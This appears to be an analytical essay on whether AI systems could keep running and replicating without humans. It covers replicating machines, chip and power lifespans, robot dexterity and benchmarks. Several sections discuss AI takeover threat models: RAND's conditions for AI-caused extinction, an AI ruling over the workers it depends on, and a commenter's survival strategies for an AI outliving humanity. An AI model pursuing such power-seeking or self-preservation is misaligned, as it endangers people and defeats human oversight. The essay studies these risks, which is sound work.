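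RepRap, a cheap 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer started developing at the University of Bath, is unusual because it makes parts instead of just arranging them. Sells's *Towards a Self-Manufacturing Rapid Prototyping Machine* describes a printer that made a set of its own plastic parts. People did all the assembly, adding motors, electronics and fasteners from elsewhere. The working copy then printed one of its own parts, which passes a small part of the Fertility Test. According to RepRap's website, the printer can make 70% of itself, and later versions should be able to make their own circuits, though not the chips. Such percentages depend heavily on what people count. Sells left out the fasteners, and a count of parts gives a plastic bracket the same weight as a microprocessor.

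RepRap did succeed in spreading quickly. *RepRap* (Jones, Haufe and colleagues, 2011) estimates that there were about 4,500 machines after two and a half years. This growth depended on owners who enjoyed building printers and on factories that sold cheap motors. Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016) argues that Bowyer was wrong to minimize bought parts when this made the machine weaker and harder to adjust. It points out that bees don't make everything they need either, since they rely on flowers. Using more bought parts seems like the right advice for someone who wants a good printer. But it also means that market pressure can reduce closure, because buying a part is often cheaper than making it. An industry might therefore become very productive without getting any closer to surviving on its own.

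Robot factories show the same thing on a larger scale. Freitas and Zachary report that in 1980 the Japanese firm Fanuc announced a plant where robots would make other robots, with about 100 people supervising. In February 2025 the American firm Apptronik announced that its humanoids would eventually help to build more humanoids at factories run by the manufacturer Jabil. Both plans automate one stage of production, and someone still has to supply the steel and chips and build the next factory.

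### Cells and economies

A bacterium meets the definition far better than any of these machines. Given sugar and a few mineral salts, many bacteria can make every other molecule they need, including the machinery that reads and copies their DNA. Bacteria that live on sunlight don't need the sugar. Bacteria routinely pass NASA's final step, and fast-growing species can double in number in well under an hour.

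Even so, a cell can leave some of the work to its surroundings, so a replicator may be small just because it does less of the work itself. In 2016 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with only 473 genes, fewer than any other known organism that can grow by itself in the laboratory. It needs so few because its growth medium contains many molecules that other bacteria make for themselves. A virus depends on its surroundings much more, since it brings instructions to a cell that already has everything else. This is why the NASA team compared viruses with the robot and its fuse.

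Bacteria fall short on von Neumann's $D$ because they make copies of themselves and a wide range of chemicals, but not lathes or solar panels. An industrial economy makes chemicals, lathes and solar panels, but no single machine in it can reproduce.

Freitas and Gilbreath think an industrial economy that includes people clearly can replicate, because it makes the machines that make all its other machines. This is the best evidence that a system that builds chips can reach full closure. It holds for the world economy but not for most countries. An economy that imports its chips or refined gallium is not fully closed, even if imports are a small part of what it consumes.

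It also counts the workers as part of the system, since they run the machines and the economy feeds them and trains their successors. To judge whether machines could manage alone, we have to leave the workers out, and then nearly every industry has gaps. Freitas and Gilbreath wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown", and nobody seems to have settled the question since. A company or an AI system might build one if a few factories were enough, but if it took most of world industry, robots would have to spread that widely first.

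### Molecular machines as an alternative

Cotra suggests that a mature AI civilisation might run inside microscopic machines, similar to bacteria, that copy themselves within hours using common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If an AI system could build such machines early, today's mines, chip factories and humanoid robots would matter much less.

Forethought places this kind of nanotechnology after the robot factories. It argues that the technology could replicate quickly because small objects have more surface for their mass, so they can take in material faster. It also cites fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. Forethought prefers these to bacteria as a guide because a bacterium may be too simple to rebuild the machines of a modern economy. But fruit flies and rats don't build machines either, so they show only that complicated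 things can replicate quickly, not that something able to rebuild an economy could.

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed the best-known design for molecular machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and gave much more of the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). His "assemblers" would carry reactive molecules to exact positions so that each one bonded where the designer intended. By repeating this many times, an assembler could build an object with almost every atom in a planned place. It could also build other assemblers this way. Drexler pointed to the ribosome, which builds proteins in cells, as proof that molecular machines can build other molecules from instructions.

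Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a form of carbon, disagreed in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001). He began by calculating that an assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to place $6\times10^{23}$ atoms, roughly the number in 12 grams of carbon. Assemblers would therefore be useful only in enormous numbers, which is why the idea depended on their copying themselves.

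He then gave two reasons to think they wouldn't work. In a chemical reaction, several atoms around the bond move together, so to control the reaction a machine would need a tiny arm for each of them. Since the arms would themselves be made of atoms, there wouldn't be room for them all (the "fat fingers" problem). The atoms would also stick to the arms and not come off where they should (the "sticky fingers" problem).

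Drexler and several colleagues replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would control where whole reactive molecules met, and the molecules would then react by ordinary chemistry. Ribosomes and enzymes also work without fingers. In a 2003 exchange of letters in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked what liquid it would work in. Enzymes as we know them need water, and nobody knows how to make steel or silicon chips with chemistry that works in water. Drexler answered that he meant a kind of miniature factory, with conveyors and positioning devices, that would use no enzymes and need no liquid. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together in the right place doesn't make them react in the right way.

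Drexler's side of the argument about fingers was stronger, because Smalley had attacked a machine that Drexler wasn't proposing. Smalley's later point is harder to dismiss. Cells prove that molecular machines can replicate in water using a particular set of soft materials, but not that machines made of stiff, dry materials can do the same or build a wide enough range of things. Drexler offered detailed calculations, and the dispute was largely about whether they were enough.

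Later assessments didn't settle the question. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. The physicist Richard Jones argued in *Soft Machines* (2004) that rigid engineering is poorly suited to a scale where everything shakes and sticks, and that cells do well by exploiting these conditions. The US National Research Council was more open in *A Matter of Size* (2006), which concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of products of such systems, and recommended experiments.

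Some experiments have since achieved parts of what Drexler wanted. In 2013 a group led by the chemist David Leigh reported an artificial molecule that moved along a track, picked up amino acids in order and joined them together. It took about twelve hours to add each link, while a ribosome adds several a second. The molecule also destroyed its track as it went and couldn't copy itself. By then Drexler had moved away from free-roaming replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that a molecular factory could expand production without containing any device that could replicate on its own. That factory would have the same closure problem as a large factory, because it would need an outside supply of purified chemicals and power.

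Engineered cells are a more modest alternative. They can already replicate, but they cannot make chips or anything else that could run a system like today's AI. AI has become very good at predicting and designing proteins, work that won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so it may well shorten the search for cells or molecular machines that can make a wider range of things. People and ordinary machines still have to make and test the designs in laboratories. A molecular route to self-sufficiency could therefore arrive sooner than the history of the field suggests, but nobody has a working device from which to estimate when.

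## Whether AI could keep itself running without people

Without molecular machines, an AI that outlived humanity would have to keep ordinary mines, power plants and chip factories running. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposed self-sufficiency as a milestone because people disagree about whether AGI has already arrived. She calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if they could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died, starting with the chips, robots and factories that existed at that moment.

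Cotra uses "indefinitely" to mean until growth runs into physical limits. This is a much harder test than staying switched on, and an AI that ran on leftover solar panels for thirty years and then stopped would fail it. To stay switched on, the AI systems would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply, buildings and chips. To multiply, they would have to carry out every step from mining quartz to building data centres. To keep multiplying, they would also have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

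Whether an AI passes the test also depends on what people have already built and handed over. Suppose an AI could run a power plant through robots, but electricity companies still employ people to do it. If everyone died, the AI would lack the robots to keep the grid up, though Cotra allows that it might improvise. The same AI might pass if robots already did the job. Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition, because she doubts that the AI industry would take more than a couple of years to automate itself once it could. The industry faces little regulation and is open to new technology, and AI companies could take over suppliers that lagged behind.

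Her reasons fit AI laboratories and chip designers better than the rest of the supply chain. Governments regulate electricity companies heavily, and copper mines sell most of their copper to customers outside the AI industry. Although an AI company can build its own power plant, it can't easily buy every mine.

### The argument from self-destruction

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would be committing "murder-suicide", because people run the power plants and make the replacement chips.

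AI Impacts argues that even a highly capable AI couldn't be confident of working out how to do all these jobs itself until it had tried. Most people have hands that could do a chip technician's work, but they would still have to learn how. An AI with excellent robots and no practice at making chips would be risking its future on untested skills. This gives a cautious AI a strong reason to wait, though it doesn't prove that a reckless one would fail. AI Impacts also says the argument applies only to an AI with long-term goals, since one that didn't care about its future would lose nothing it valued. Such an AI would also have less reason to seize power.

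RAND, an American research institute, reached a related conclusion in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team looked at nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the climate, and judged that AI would find it very hard, though not impossible, to cause extinction by these means. To succeed, it would need four things:

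- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems
- the ability to persuade or deceive people
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

If any of these were missing, the team concluded, the attempt would fail.

The maintainers matter because some people would survive the initial disaster, and the AI would have to keep acting after society collapsed. In the disease scenario, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. So RAND expects the AI to stop before it had killed everyone. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 survivors. If 50 million people now keep AI running, about 5,000 of them would survive, too few and too randomly scattered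 to run a power grid.

RAND's condition is easier to meet than Cotra's, because the AI would only have to last until the remaining people were dead. Vermeer also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions that RAND considers necessary for causing extinction, perhaps by accident.

A commenter on the AI Impacts essay complained that it never considers these problems from the perspective of an AI trying to survive, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The AI could run on existing hardware while it built whatever was missing, use simpler chips, and try to relearn what the dead engineers knew.

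### How long existing chips would last

AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at five to seven years, which is longer than many people quote. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats a claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces that claim to a social media post quoting an unnamed Google engineer. The engineer, probably speaking in a paid interview with a research firm, offered an opinion but no failure data.

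Better evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95% of the GPUs in the cages that got the coldest air survived three years. In those cages, more than 90% of GPUs in the best positions and more than 60% in the worst survived six years. Goedecke also cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use. He cites another statement, by the head of Amazon's cloud business, that it had never retired a server with A100s, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2020. Nvidia's finance chief says in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) that GPUs shipped six years earlier are still fully used. All of these companies gain if customers and investors believe that chips last, but the Titan data also suggest that GPUs can last for years.

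Newer chips run hotter and may fail sooner. *Hardware lifecycle, warranty, and retirement for AI data centers* derives a failure rate of about 9% a year from Meta's training of Llama 3, a large language model. The worst positions in Titan's coldest cages give a similar rate, at about 8%. If a fraction $f$ of chips fails each year and nobody repairs any, the share still working after $t$ years is

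$$s(t)=(1-f)^t.$$

| Years without repairs | Working, at 1.7% a year (Titan's coldest cages, first three years) | Working, at 9% a year (Llama 3 training) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 57% |
| 10 | 84% | 39% |
| 20 | 71% | 15% |
| 40 | 50% | 2% |

Failure rates usually rise as equipment ages, so the later rows are optimistic. But not every fault that interrupts training destroys a chip.

A six-year lifespan better reflects how long companies find a chip worth keeping than how long it can work. SiliconANGLE reports that six years is becoming the standard in company accounts, and Epoch AI, a research institute, bases the server lifespans in its cost estimates partly on those accounts. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports an investor's view that the hardware can be worthless in as little as three years. But a chip can lose its value long before it breaks. Princeton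 CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power earns more by giving that power to newer, more efficient chips. Titan also closed to make way for a better machine.

If everyone were dead, there would be no newer chips to compete with, and an AI could run the old ones until they broke. It could also get by on fewer. If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, 1% of the world's AI chips would still be working after about 49 years. So for an AI that could run on far less computing power, the five-to-seven-year figure greatly overstates the urgency of making new chips.

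### Electricity and robots would run out sooner

Electricity is a much more urgent problem. Data centres typically keep enough fuel on site to run their backup generators for a day or two. Coal plants hold weeks of fuel, but people have to move it. Gas plants need a steady supply by pipeline, and nuclear reactors are designed to shut down when they lose their connection to the grid. As plants went offline, the grid would probably split up and fail well before the chips did.

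Only data centres that a dam or a solar farm could supply directly would be left. Solar panels lose only about half a per cent of their output each year, though the inverters that convert their current often need replacing after ten to fifteen years. A server with eight H100s, a common AI chip, draws about 10 kilowatts, so a solar farm with an average output of one megawatt could run about a hundred such servers, or fewer once cooling is included. It wouldn't need batteries if the AI could stop at dusk and start again in the morning. But somebody would have to connect the site and fit it with suitable controls before the grid failed.

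A surviving AI would then need robots to repair the panels and rebuild the industry. Suppose a robot lasts $L$ years, and each robot's labour adds $b$ new robots a year, after it has done its share of the work in mines, factories and power plants. The number of robots holds steady or grows only if

$$bL\geq 1.$$

If robots last two years, each has to add at least half a robot a year to keep their number from falling. If each adds only a quarter, the number halves about every 2.8 years. Without people, this rate, $b$, is effectively zero today because robots can't yet run the whole production chain. Lee worries about robots that break after a week because a motor in the elbow wears down. Thousands of working GPUs wouldn't help if all the robots broke before they had rebuilt that chain.

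### Whether simpler chips would do

Data centres contain only part of the world's usable hardware. Fortune (2025) notes that graphics processors in gaming consoles could do AI work, and cites Yardeni Research on networks that combine idle chips in homes, offices and universities. Such a network can keep working after losing some of its computers. But it runs over telephone and internet lines that people repair, and each console needs power wherever it is. After a global blackout, an AI would have to collect the consoles before it could use them.

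New chips would also be easier to make if they could be cruder. The first AI chip Google put in its data centres, in 2015, was made with a process several generations older than the H100's, which didn't require ASML's most advanced machines. At simple 8-bit arithmetic, the chip's peak output per watt was a little under half that of an H100. Its memory was a bigger weakness, because the chip could read only about a tenth as much data per watt. Language models spend much of their time reading from memory when they write text, so they would run far less efficiently on this chip. It also wasn't designed to train them. An AI with plenty of sunlight and no competitors might still accept these limits.

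Simpler chips would therefore shorten the list of machines to rebuild, perhaps by a lot, but the number of manufacturing steps would fall much less than the quality of the chips. Even an older factory needs very pure silicon, specialised chemicals, printing machines and replacements for all its worn parts.

### What the vanished workers knew

Lee imagines that the chip workers vanish but their machines and textbooks stay, to show how much of the workers' knowledge nobody has written down. He thinks restarting the factories might take decades because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something specific, such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. The survivors still have human hands, working power plants and an economy to support them, so any delay comes from missing knowledge. An AI without people would face that delay on top of its shortage of robots.

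Cotra replies that AI systems will already have this knowledge. Automating the work of scarce experts is profitable, so companies will train AI on it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the results. She also argues that AI may become very good at picking up new skills. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by experimenting.

The reply about training works best for the most valuable jobs. Clara Collier, who interviewed the pair, asked about the thousands of parts further up the supply chain, where companies have less reason to train AI on every detail. Cotra expects general-purpose robotics to cover those, so her case for the obscure jobs depends on AI's ability to learn tasks that nobody trained it to do.

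The speed of that learning depends partly on the factory. A wafer can take about three months to go through all the steps for an advanced chip, so even an AI thinking a thousand times faster than an engineer would have to wait for the result. It could shorten the wait by testing single steps and running many trials at once, if it had enough machines and robots.

The United States once had to recover lost knowledge of this kind. It stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads, around the end of the Cold War, and wanted more about a decade later. Few records survived and most of the experts had left. The new material kept having problems until engineers discovered that the original had depended on an impurity, which modern methods were removing. The original makers hadn't known it mattered. An AI trained on everything they wrote or could have explained would have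 missed it too, but the engineers found it through experiments after several years.

I would expect an AI to meet many such problems at once in chipmaking.

Even so, the AI could survive the "decades" Lee describes if a small stock of chips lasted that long and the AI kept its robots and power supply working throughout.

### How much of the work machines do today

Software already handles many failures in data centres without human help. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes one system, C4, that finds faulty components during AI training and starts recovery automatically. This gets the training job running again but does not repair the faulty component, so data centres need spare machines. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), which draws on two and a half years of error records from a large AI system,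 estimates that operators would need 5 to 20% extra capacity to cover GPU failures. If 9% of chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, a 5% reserve would last about six months and a 20% reserve about two years.

Physical repair is much less automated. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* sets the goal of "self-maintaining datacenters", with robots doing everything from installing racks to removing old ones. So far its robots work on the network, cleaning and installing optical fibres and handling the small plugs that connect them. Even this is difficult, because cables bend, cross and hide one another from the camera. Microsoft says servicing hardware the usual way still takes many technicians and hours to days.

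Meta's trials with cables and power buttons are at a similar stage. The claim in TechRadar's headline that robots could replace up to 80% of the human workload comes from one worker's estimate. ServerNews' *Meta внедряет роботов в ЦОД для замены людей* (2026), summarising a report in *Wired*, describes the replacement of people as very slow. If robots did take over 80% of the work at Hyperion, which Information Age expects to have 1,000 permanent jobs, about 200 people would still be needed.

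Chip factories have gone further in automating routine work, though even TSMC's highly automated Arizona site needs thousands of people. Lee suspects that most routine tasks in such factories are already automated, and that companies mainly need people with rare knowledge who will come in at night when a machine breaks. If so, the remaining jobs are the hardest to automate. Toolmakers have begun to automate them. In 2024 Lam Research, which makes wafer-etching machines, introduced Dextro, a mobile robot arm that installs replacements for worn parts and tightens bolts to exact specifications, but a technician has to guide it.

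### Needing fewer people

AI could come to depend much less on human skill while still needing people for physical work. Lee can imagine an AI running a whole society in which people wear cameras and earpieces and the AI tells them exactly what to do. He thinks this might be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. The AI would no longer need experts, since anyone able-bodied could follow its instructions, but it would still stop running if those people died.

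An AI could also hold power over people it depended on, as kings depended on farmers. Cotra thinks AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical tasks, so she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. Those workers would have some bargaining power because they could refuse to cooperate. AI Impacts argues that winning over everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, would be much harder than persuading a small group chosen for the purpose. Dependence on people therefore makes a takeover harder but still possible, though an AI that depended on people could not survive for long if they went extinct.

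How much bargaining power people would have depends on how many of them the AI needs. Cotra guesses that today it would need tens of millions. She asked Lee whether an AI civilisation might eventually run on millions of robots and only a few thousand people, who would do odd jobs like those of factory workers who still pick things up and put them down. Lee said no, because machines might do 99% of a task but a person has to be there for the other 1%, and that remaining work is scattered across mines, forests, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings.

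If 50 million people keep AI running and machines take over 99% of their work, the remaining work would still occupy 500,000 people. That number could fall further if the work were all in one place, but it is scattered, and each site needs its own cover. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40 hours a week. The 400 or so sites on Globaia's map would therefore need about 1,700 people, close to the number Cotra has in mind. Adding 30,000 power plants would bring the total to nearly 130,000, not counting anyone who maintains telephone lines. An AI could reduce this by closing most of the sites, or by letting small faults wait until a travelling crew arrived.

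Lee gives another reason to doubt that there would be a long period in which AI needs only a few thousand people. If so few bodies were enough, the AI could use humanoids that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them, even if they were expensive. He also accepts that reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with, for instance, bigger knobs. The last few thousand people would then be hard to replace only if robots couldn't do their jobs at any price.

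Cotra thinks the number of workers an AI needs matters most when it is small. An AI that needs ten million workers also depends on much of the world economy continuing to run. But if it needs only a few hundred or a few thousand, a small group of people could keep it running after everyone else was gone, whether they had joined it willingly or under threat.

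## What robots can do, and the dispute over dexterity

How many people an AI would still need depends largely on what robots can do with their hands. Walking is no longer the main obstacle. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes robotics researchers turning from walking to finer work, such as aligning gears and connecting cables. This work takes dexterity, the skill of handling varied objects with hands or grippers, including control of force. A technician needs dexterity to reseat a processor or replace a cooling pad, and robots are still much worse at it than people.

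Cotra asks whether robots' limited dexterity is due to "bad bodies" or "bad brains". She leans towards bad brains. Brains would be quicker to improve, because factories would have to make better hands for every robot.

### From demonstrations to motor commands

Most of the newest robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model that has learned from text and pictures. As the roboticist Benjie Holson explains in the Scientific American article *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, such a model can already recognize a teapot and infer that someone might want to fill it with water. The rest of its training can focus on movement.

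Examples of movement come mainly from teleoperation. Brooks quotes Holson's account of the usual method, in which a person moves one copy of a robot arm by hand while a second copy follows, or steers the robot with a virtual reality headset and controllers. The person repeats a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. The computer stores the camera images and the robot's movements, and the model learns to predict the person's actions from the images. Researchers call this imitation learning.

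Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) sets out the recipe for one such model, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. It used 147 million samples of images and text, plus 15,060 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot. Training had three stages:

1. The model learned movements as a series of codes from a fixed list, predicting the next code much as a language model predicts the next word.
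2. It learned to produce smooth, continuous movements for different robots, using a method called flow matching.
3. It practised on real robots under real conditions.

Flow matching deals with the fact that there are often several good ways to do something. If half the demonstrators reach around a cup to the left and half to the right, a model that averages them will knock the cup over. In the usual version, training takes a short recorded movement $a$ and some random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them:

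$$a_s=(1-s)\,\epsilon+s\,a,\qquad 0\le s\le 1.$$

The network receives the mixture, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to output the direction from the noise to the real movement, $a-\epsilon$. To choose a movement, the robot starts with fresh noise and adjusts it in a few small steps, using the network's directions. This produces one good movement instead of the average of several. Physical Intelligence, an American company that develops robot software, used this method in its 2024 model π0 to plan up to a second of movement at a time.

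When a robot trained by imitation makes a small mistake, it ends up in a position no demonstrator was in, so its next move is likely to be worse. If a task has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 98% of the time but can't recover from errors, it will finish only $0.98^{20}\approx 67\%$ of its attempts. Meituan's developers therefore had people interrupt the robot when it went wrong. Their method pairs the bad stretch of movement with the person's correction, so that the model learns what to avoid as well as what to do.

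### What trial and error adds

Robots can go beyond imitation by using reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. Physical Intelligence described one version in November 2025 for its model π*0.6. A second network learned to estimate how close the robot was to finishing. The developers used these estimates to label each movement as better or worse than expected, trained the main model on both kinds, and prompted it to produce the better kind. The company reported that this more than doubled the work done per hour and roughly halved failures on some of the hardest tasks. One robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours, and another folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption.

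Practice on real robots is slow because somebody has to reset the scene and judge each attempt. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes an attempt to automate this on eight two-armed robot stations. AI agents wrote the programs that reset the workspace and checked for success, then edited the training code. The check for inserting a pin combined the camera view with the gripper's height and an estimate of force. The robots reached up to 99% success at pushing a T-shaped block into place, sorting pins and cutting a cable tie.

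These tasks are narrow, and learning did not speed up in proportion to the number of robots. Going from one station to eight cut the learning time from about five hours to two for the block, and from over 90 minutes to about 40 for the pin. All three coding agents tested on the block succeeded in simulation, but two failed with real robots.

Simulation lets a robot practise thousands of times faster than real time, which has worked very well for walking. Handling objects is harder to simulate. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* attributes real-world failures at tasks that were easy in the simulator to friction, squishy materials and quirks of lighting.

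### What independent tests have found

Outsiders know little about how capable the best American robots are. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, from October 2026, finds almost no independent evaluation of the top models. Companies such as Figure, 1X, Generalist and Skild have mainly used videos and blog posts to show what their robots can do.

The most useful comparison with people comes from PhAIL, a test that Positronic Robotics launched in March 2026. A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper had to move wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The staff running the test didn't know which model was controlling the arm. People also did the job, both by hand and by teleoperating the same robot.

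| Who or what did the work | Items per hour | Share of items moved in the time allowed | Minutes between failures or human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person, teleoperating the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 (Physical Intelligence) | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 |
| GR00T N1.6 (Nvidia) | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 |

The best model worked at about 5% of the speed of a person working by hand. The models were also easy to disrupt. The share of items that GR00T moved fell by 22 percentage points when the testers placed the camera so that one bin hid the other, a change a person would hardly notice.

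The models did best on the objects with the most training data. Spoons, with 340 minutes of demonstrations, had an average completion rate of 50%, while batteries, with 134 minutes, had 27%. This suggests that more data helps, but there were only four objects, and a battery may be harder to pick up than a spoon. The results are also weak evidence about the best robots of late 2026, because all four models were publicly available and Positronic adapted them to the task with a fairly small set of recordings.

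Other tests on real robots gave similar results. RoboChallenge covers 30 everyday tasks, including placing objects and using tools. According to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026), the leading model in January succeeded in 50.33% of attempts and was the only one to succeed in more than half. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that robots still struggle in unstructured environments.

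Many published success rates come from too few trials to be reliable. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers, which typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* calculates that if a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80.5% to 95.9%. Narrowing that range to about two percentage points either way takes 1,030 trials.

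### What the companies report

Companies report much better results, especially on jobs their robots have trained for. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model so far. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Apptronik's humanoids used this model on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz factories in Hungary and Germany. They took loose parts from containers and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed, with a 96% success rate.

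A 96% success rate means one failure in 25. If that rate applied to each part and a robot handled one every 30 seconds, it would make a mistake about every 12 minutes, and a person would have to deal with any it didn't correct itself. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining 4% to be difficult. It also reports that Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, says developers have to choose between very high accuracy in particular jobs and the ability to do many different ones.

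DeepMind also tested the model on more than 200 laboratory tasks, such as tying a bow and using a pipette. Success rates were 30 to 100% higher than the previous version's, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. These relative improvements are hard to interpret, since a 100% improvement could raise a robot's success rate from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%.

Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, has reported one of the longest factory trials. It said in November 2025 that its robots had worked ten-hour shifts at a BMW plant, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in over 1,250 hours. That averages about one part every 50 seconds. The company's targets were more than 99% correct placement and no human intervention during a shift. The job is useful, but the parts are always the same and arrive in the same place.

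Unfamiliar tasks are much harder. LiberAI (2026) asked a language model to propose 60 tasks, and its robot tried each one ten times without having seen any robot demonstrations of it. The robot succeeded in 63.5% of attempts at tasks that involved picking something up and putting it down, 34% at other handling tasks, 10.5% at the longest and hardest tasks, and 36% overall. This is also a company's own test, but 600 trials is a respectable number, and the company published the result even though its robot failed in most of them.

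Robots cope better with unfamiliar places if they have trained in enough different ones. In April 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that π0.5, after training in about 100 places, could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in new homes almost as well as a model that had trained in those homes. Yet π0.5 was still too slow and unreliable for a warehouse, moving only 64 items an hour in PhAIL's test.

### Moravec's paradox

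Physical Intelligence describes Moravec's paradox as a mismatch between what is hard for people and what is hard for machines. Computers can easily play chess or plan a route through traffic, but picking up a chess piece or making a peanut butter sandwich is exceptionally difficult for them. The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in the 1980s attributed the mismatch to evolution, much as Brooks did. People see and move so easily that they don't notice how much their brains are doing, while abstract reasoning feels hard because they aren't very good at it.

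A simpler explanation, compatible with Moravec's, may be the lack of training data for physical tasks. People have written down a great deal of mathematics and computer code, but almost nobody has recorded what their fingers do when they tie a shoelace.

The pattern persists in the newest AI systems. Understanding Robots examined how GPT-6 Astra, a general language model, briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks. Astra did very well when the difficulty was intellectual, as in arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but it struggled with precise movements. The best specialised robot models were better at precise movements but struggled with the intellectual tasks. Astra had the highest average because enough of the tasks were intellectual.

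Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, found something similar in November 2026 with a simulated humanoid. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best of nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts. All nine moved around a warehouse perfectly, and Astra also played a toy piano. But none put any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. When they moved a box onto a shelf, they squeezed it between the robot's palms without using its fingers.

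The paradox no longer holds for every physical task. At Beijing's robot games in August 2026, a humanoid beat the human world record for 100 metres. The runners stopped by crashing into a barrier, and one caught fire. Lee suggests that dancing and other large movements are fairly easy for robots because they are "just physics". Picking something up without crushing it is harder, because the robot has to apply the right amount of force to an object that may be unfamiliar.

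General language models are also starting to control robot arms directly. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model only to list the steps of a task, such as getting a rag before cleaning up a spill. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes Astra choosing exact positions for the gripper and using a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge as a reference for a painting. Astra pauses for seconds at a time between movements, which makes it too slow for most work. Some researchers think such models could replace specialised ones entirely. Others point out that a robot needs to react quickly, and probably needs a small model on board in case the internet connection fails.

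### Brooks's argument about touch

In his 2025 essay, Brooks argues that the companies spending most on humanoids are teaching them in a way that can't work. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Human dexterity relies on a rich sense of touch and force.
2. The data that companies use to train humanoids leave out almost all of it.
3. Learning from huge amounts of data succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers had already found a good way to capture and present those inputs. Nobody has done this for touch.
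4. So training on such data won't make today's humanoids dexterous.

Brooks has a commercial interest in this dispute, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment. But he has worked on robot hands since the 1970s, and he supports his claims about touch with decades of research on people.

#### Whether dexterity needs touch

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch and tension. Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took four times as long, repeatedly failing to pick up a match and fumbling with the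 one she finally got hold of.

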